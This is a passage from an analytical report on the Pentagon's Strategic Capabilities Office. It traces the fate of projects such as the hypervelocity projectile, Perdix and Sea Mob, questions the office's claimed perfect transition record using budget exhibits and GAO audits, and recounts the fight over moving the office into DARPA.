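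In its fiscal 2022 budget request, the Navy proposed ending its work on both the railgun and the projectile. The projectile reappeared in December 2025 among the planned weapons of a proposed new battleship. In 2024 the Army set out plans for a prototype battery of wheeled 155-millimeter guns that would fire the projectile at aircraft and missiles, with delivery due by the end of fiscal 2027. A prototype battery is not a purchase in quantity, and the Army could still drop it, but the Army does plan to own the weapon, and no service has such a plan for the arsenal plane or Perdix.

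Technical trouble explains the delays better than it explains the Navy's decision, which came after the successful interception. Unclear ownership may have mattered more. In 2015 the office intended to hand the projectile to the Missile Defense Agency, the Navy "and, or the Army," so no single organization had to budget for it. The Navy had to find room for the projectile alongside interceptor missiles it already trusted. The Army had more to gain, because it has far more howitzers than air-defense launchers.

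### Canceled or secret?

Some projects disappear from the office's budgets only because their names change. In 2015 the office had a project called ISR Denial, to "disrupt enemy targeting of critical U.S. assets." The 2017 budget doesn't list ISR Denial among current projects, but it lists TEM II, with its purpose described in the same words. The 2018 budget doesn't list TEM II, but it lists Serenity, with the same description, most of TEM II's work plan and the same $18.0 million for fiscal 2018. Someone searching by name would count two cancellations, although the work apparently continued.

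Funding can also be listed under an unrelated project's name. The Gen 7 budget line is too small and too late to have paid for the China Lake trial, but the 2017 budget includes a "large air-dropped micro-UAV swarm demonstration" in that fiscal year under MALD-X, a project to upgrade an air-launched decoy.

Something similar could have happened to the gun. The year its funding stopped, the office requested $103.3 million for a new project called Wildcat, with the published purpose of demonstrating the "feasibility and operational utility of artillery." The plan was to complete new projectile designs, and the rest is classified, so Wildcat might equally have been the next stage of the hypervelocity work or a long-range shell with no role in missile defense. The projectile's later history can be traced either way, because the Army's plans are public.

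Perdix may have continued in secret, but this is not very likely. Roper refused to describe some of its missions because he thought surprise was the key to using new technology well, and a service could have bought a few hundred drones out of a classified account without anyone noticing. But mass production would be harder to hide, and the office had publicly advertised for manufacturers. The simpler explanation is that Perdix ended quietly or was absorbed into a larger drone such as Hornet's Nest.

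The arsenal plane is the hardest of the three to judge. The Pentagon withheld the aircraft's identity from the start, and Alternative Strike was still receiving large sums two years after Carter's speech. Photographers would probably have spotted a heavily rebuilt bomber by now. But a B-52 with new software and a different weapon under its wings would look much like any other, because B-52s routinely carry test missiles.

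## Does the official success rate hold up, and how have outsiders judged the office?

In 2017 the Strategic Capabilities Office claimed a perfect record. Federal News Network reported that the services had accepted all six technologies the office had offered them. Another 28 projects were under way, five of them close to a handover. Roper told the Senate Appropriations Committee that whenever the office prototyped and demonstrated a concept, "the services have taken them from us every single time."

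Roper's claim covers only projects that reached a demonstration. In the same answer, he said that failures ought to happen during prototyping. Dropping weak ideas early is a sensible part of the office's job, but it means his claim doesn't count those failures.

The article describes the six as "accepted" by the services in one place and as programs of record in another. On the six-step yardstick, acceptance could mean only a handover, while becoming a program of record would also mean service funding. The article doesn't name the six, so readers can't check which description fits.

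### Who paid for the six?

At most two of the six successes can have come through the office's main budget line, unless the office was counting projects it was still paying for. The May 2017 budget exhibit from the Office of the Secretary of Defense shows that all the money the line received before fiscal 2016 went to five projects: the hypervelocity projectile, Enhanced Munitions, Advanced Navigation, Assured Tactical C2 and ISR Denial, which later became TEM II. All five were still receiving money in fiscal 2016, when three more joined them. Only Assured Tactical C2 and TEM II had no money for fiscal 2017.

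The other four or more projects probably ran on the services' own money, perhaps with some help from the office's smaller budget line for studies. A service that has paid for a project all along has little reason to refuse it at the end. The anti-ship SM-6, which the Navy managed itself, may well be one of the six. If the rest were like it, the perfect record is mainly evidence that the office chose willing partners.

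### Six out of how many?

Counting only finished projects, six of six succeeded, or 100 percent. Counting all 34 projects, the figure is 18 percent. Neither is a true success rate, because the higher figure leaves out any project the office dropped early and the lower one treats 28 unfinished projects as failures. If the five projects that were close had gone through the next month, the lower figure would have risen to 32 percent with no improvement in the office's performance.

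The office's success rate among concluded projects depends on how many it had dropped by 2017, and that number is missing. The rate would be 75 percent (six of eight) if it had dropped two projects and 50 percent (six of twelve) if it had dropped six.

Six projects is also a small sample. If each project had a 70 percent chance of success, independent of the others, the office would still get six successes in a row about 12 percent of the time (0.7⁶). And the first projects to finish in a five-year-old office are likely to be the quick ones, such as changes to a missile already in service. Harder projects would show up in the count later.

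A fair way to calculate the success rate would be to follow every project begun in the same few years until it ended, then find the share that a service had taken. This would include dropped projects without counting unfinished ones against the office, but projects of this kind can easily take five years or more to end.

Public budgets allow a rough check of the success rate. In fiscal 2016, the main budget line's full $460.0 million went to eight projects. By the fiscal 2019 request, shown in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's February 2018 exhibit, six of the eight no longer received money. The other two were Sea Dragon, which puts an existing weapon on an existing Navy platform, and TEM II, renamed Serenity.

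The two exhibits give a date and a recipient for three handovers: Assured Tactical C2, the small-boat project Sea Mob and the first phase of TEM. The recipient listed for Assured Tactical C2 is just "the Services." A fourth project, the MALD-X decoy, was intended for a program of record but had no handover date. The Army later made plans for a fifth, the hypervelocity projectile. Advanced Navigation and Enhanced Munitions have no named recipient.

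At most five of the eight had a service expected to take them, and most of those handovers were planned rather than confirmed. The three with dates received only $53.5 million combined in fiscal 2016, about 12 percent of the budget line. The sample is also biased because it leaves out anything the office dropped before 2016 or never moved out of the study line.

### Five lesser-known projects

The table shows what the office planned for five projects that have received much less attention than the arsenal plane or Perdix. The sums include planned and requested money.

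| Project | What it does | Planned handover | Office funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea Mob | Unmanned boats that cooperate as a swarm | To the Marine Corps and Navy in fiscal 2019 | $48.5 million for fiscal 2016–2018, then nothing |
| Third Eye | Combines data from many sensors to track and target | To unnamed service programs of record, around fiscal 2019 | $94.4 million for fiscal 2017–2019, with 2019 as the last year |
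| MALD-X | Upgrades a small decoy launched from aircraft | To an unnamed program of record, no date | $53.6 million for fiscal 2016–2017, then nothing |
| TEM, first phase | Disrupts enemy targeting | To the Navy in fiscal 2017 | $18.2 million in fiscal 2016; a second phase followed |
| Anti-ship ATACMS | Lets an Army land-attack missile hit ships | None stated | No line under that name |

These are the office's own forecasts, without confirmation from a service.

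Some of the plans are more convincing than others. MALD-X has a good case because service program offices were already partners in the testing, with the stated aim of reaching a program of record sooner. (Its budget also paid for drone-swarm demonstrations, so not all of the $53.6 million went to the decoy.)

By the end of fiscal 2016, the Sea Mob team had converted an inflatable boat to sail itself over a long distance and had used another converted vessel to carry supplies from ship to shore. For fiscal 2018, the team planned to finish the technical data packages, the documents another organization needs to build and maintain the system. Finishing them would help prepare for a handover, but the plan lists two recipients, so ownership is unclear, as it is with the hypervelocity projectile.

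The Third Eye team planned to give operators a limited version in fiscal 2018, before any formal handover, and update it based on their feedback. Under the success measure, that would count as fielded even if no service had yet paid for it.

TEM's first phase was supposed to be demonstrated at sea and go to the Navy in fiscal 2017, but the exhibit shows no money for that year. Leftover 2016 money could have covered the trial, or the Navy could have paid. The office later funded a second phase with newer commercial technology, which suggests the idea still had support but doesn't show what the Navy did with the first phase.

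The anti-ship ATACMS is harder to trace because neither exhibit mentions it by name. It may be part of Strike-X, a project to find new uses for existing long-range weapons, with about $283 million for fiscal 2017 through 2019. The 2017 exhibit splits a $14 million Strike-X contract between the Army's missile research center and a Navy ship-design laboratory, and the later exhibit mentions a new munition and sensor. An anti-ship ATACMS would need both, but so would several other weapons, so the match is only a guess.

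The office's performance measures don't help much in judging its success rate. It checks each project's "completions and successes" against that project's own schedule and promised deliverables, so a team could deliver everything on time and count as a success even if no service wanted the result. The detailed plans are classified.

### The fight over DARPA

In 2018 and 2019, the office's supporters and critics publicly debated its value. Carter, as defense secretary, had the office report directly to him, but a 2018 reorganization put it under Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering. The same year, a House subcommittee proposed the "elimination or transfer" of the office's functions, according to Breaking Defense's *Top DoD Official Shank Resigns; SCO Moving To DARPA*.

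Griffin wanted to move the office into DARPA. According to C4ISRNET, he told reporters in 2019 that he and his deputy, Lisa Porter, had to review the management of dozens of projects worth a total of $1.4 billion, and that "we were out of time." DARPA already had people and procedures for such reviews, so the move would avoid adding a layer of managers. Griffin said he was a fan of the office's model.

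Griffin's argument about workload was reasonable. It also bears on the success rate, because he was responsible for checking the projects and said they weren't getting the attention they needed. Critics worried that his plan would slow the office down, since its director would report to DARPA's director, who reported to Porter, who reported to Griffin, who reported to the secretary.

The Joint Staff, Special Operations Command, Indo-Pacific Command and European Command sent Griffin memos opposing the move. Lieutenant General James Slife, vice commander of Special Operations Command, argued that DARPA works on very hard problems without a firm timeline or a link to users' requirements, while the Strategic Capabilities Office concentrated on fielding things within two to five years. The Joint Staff doubted that DARPA could do both jobs.

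These memos are good evidence that the office had satisfied customers, but those were mostly the commands that bring it problems, not the services that have to buy the solutions. Special Operations Command is a partial exception, since it buys some of its own equipment. The passages that Breaking Defense quoted are about missions and timelines and don't mention any weapon that had reached the troops. Roper, by then the Air Force's acquisition chief, declined to take a side when the reporter asked.

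Chris Shank, the office's director and a longtime friend of Griffin's, lost his job over the dispute in June 2019, after about ten months. Accounts differ on whether he quit. Shank said his integrity and belief in the office's mission mattered more to him than the friendship. Sherman (2019) wrote in *Griffin ousts SCO director, escalating fight with COCOMs and Congress* that Griffin had "ousted" him. Griffin told reporters that Shank had first supported the move, then gave Congress a package of material opposing it, which was "just not allowed." These accounts are reasonably compatible, because Breaking Defense reported that Griffin asked Shank to resign and he agreed.

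Members of both armed services committees wanted the Pentagon to slow the move. The House passed a bill that would have barred it until 30 days after the secretary sent Congress a detailed plan. Griffin said he had offered to brief four committees and only one had accepted. Thomas (2020) reports in *Kratsios Steps In After Griffin Resigns as Pentagon R&D Head* that Congress eventually took the office away from Griffin and put it under the deputy secretary.

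The final law, from December 2019, also made a concession to Griffin's side. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the director reports directly to the deputy secretary, but the deputy may hand administrative and management duties to DARPA's director. Congress also gave the deputy 180 days to set up the review team for handovers, which was meant to make them more efficient and effective. Lawmakers therefore probably did not think that every handover was already working.

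The target is easy to meet, however, because the destinations the law allows include a research and development program in a service or another defense agency. A prototype could leave the office for a laboratory, stay there for years and still count as a transition.

Congress continued to support the office. In December 2023 it gave the director a senior contracting official with power to sign the office's own agreements, once the Pentagon had submitted a plan for overseeing the arrangement. This should save time because the office would rely less on other organizations' contracting staff, but it doesn't give the military services any new reason to buy the office's prototypes.

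### What the auditors' numbers suggest

Other Pentagon prototyping programs also have high reported success rates, which makes a perfect score look less unusual. In February 2026, GAO published Pentagon figures for three programs run by the under secretary for research and engineering, none of them the Strategic Capabilities Office. According to those figures, 42 of 50 projects (84 percent) transitioned in fiscal 2023 and 11 of 14 (79 percent) in fiscal 2024.

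The definition of success is stricter than most because it requires a service program of record to receive the prototype. But the Pentagon counts a project as a failure only if it missed its technical goals or didn't "inform" a service program. A project that informed a program without joining it seems to be neither a success nor a failure, and GAO's table has no separate column for it.

The three programs also aren't closely comparable to the Strategic Capabilities Office. The largest by funding, Defense Innovation Acceleration, typically spends $1 million to $5 million a year on a project, while the office's projects often cost ten times as much or more. The services also usually pay at least half the cost of a Defense Innovation Acceleration project, which makes them more likely to keep it.

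The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, one of the three programs, shows that a high transition rate can hide problems. It reported that 19 of its 23 projects (83 percent) had transitioned in fiscal 2023, but Navy officials complained to GAO that some of the chosen projects didn't match the Navy's priorities. Army officials had thought the program's money was extra, then learned that the Pentagon would cut their other research funds to match. In 2025 the Pentagon proposed canceling the program.

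More than a decade earlier, GAO's *Defense Technology Development* (2013) examined 20 programs that help new technology reach military users. Those that kept count reported similar success rates, averaging more than 70 percent. Nearly a quarter of their recent transitions had gone to places such as test centers or companies for further work. Most programs stopped following a project around the time they stopped paying for it.

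The Navy's Future Naval Capabilities program, which did keep tracking its projects, had the highest reported rate in the audit, 86 percent. Yet of the 155 products it delivered to acquisition programs between fiscal 2006 and 2011, only 21 percent had reached the fleet. Another 35 percent were still with the programs, and 44 percent had failed to deploy. Excluding those still with the programs, roughly one in three reached the fleet.

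If the Strategic Capabilities Office's six prototypes did no better than the Navy program's, two of them would have reached operating units. They may well have done better, because the office starts with weapons the services already own, while the Navy program often starts with immature technology. But the Navy's reviewers blamed some failures on users who lost interest or lacked money, which can happen even when the prototype is good.

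GAO recommended in 2013 that the Pentagon make programs track what happens after a handover, and the Pentagon broadly agreed. It did not set up a formal group to track transitions until February 2024, and the work was still going on in August 2025. GAO reported that in August 2022 three under secretaries signed a memorandum broadening the definition of a transition to include passing a technology to industry or another government agency. That definition is reasonable for a laboratory, but a rate that includes such transfers can't be compared with an older one that counts only acquisition programs.

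### Praise without figures

Other official praise for the office offers just as little evidence of results. In January 2025 the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, credited the office and several other organizations with helping the Pentagon make "meaningful strides" in buying technology. The remark is in a note to the board's *Scaling Nontraditional Defense Innovation* (2025) and names no project.

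In his memorandum of January 9, 2026, Hegseth wrote that the Defense Innovation Unit and the Strategic Capabilities Office "succeed because they are small, fast, and focused," according to the Department of War. He did not say how many prototypes had been handed over to the services or give an example of a weapon in use. He ordered officials to prepare the paperwork for making both organizations field activities, a more permanent status within the Pentagon. The change could not take effect without a certification to Congress.

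Hegseth also reversed part of the 2019 settlement. The under secretary for research and engineering, Griffin's old post, again supervises the office's budget, planning and administration. The office's director is no longer a separate principal adviser to the secretary, a status that dated only from January 2025. The deputy secretary keeps the authority that Congress gave him. The office formally has "operational independence," but the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* describes it as "operationally aligned" under the under secretary, who is also the chief technology officer. The director's freedom probably depends on who serves as director, under secretary and deputy secretary.

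The memorandum orders a yearly review, which could help in judging the office. The first is due within 180 days, or by early July 2026. Each organization is supposed to show that it "earns its place through demonstrated impact." The Strategic Capabilities Office could start by listing its finished and dropped projects, which service, if any, took each one, and what that service then spent.
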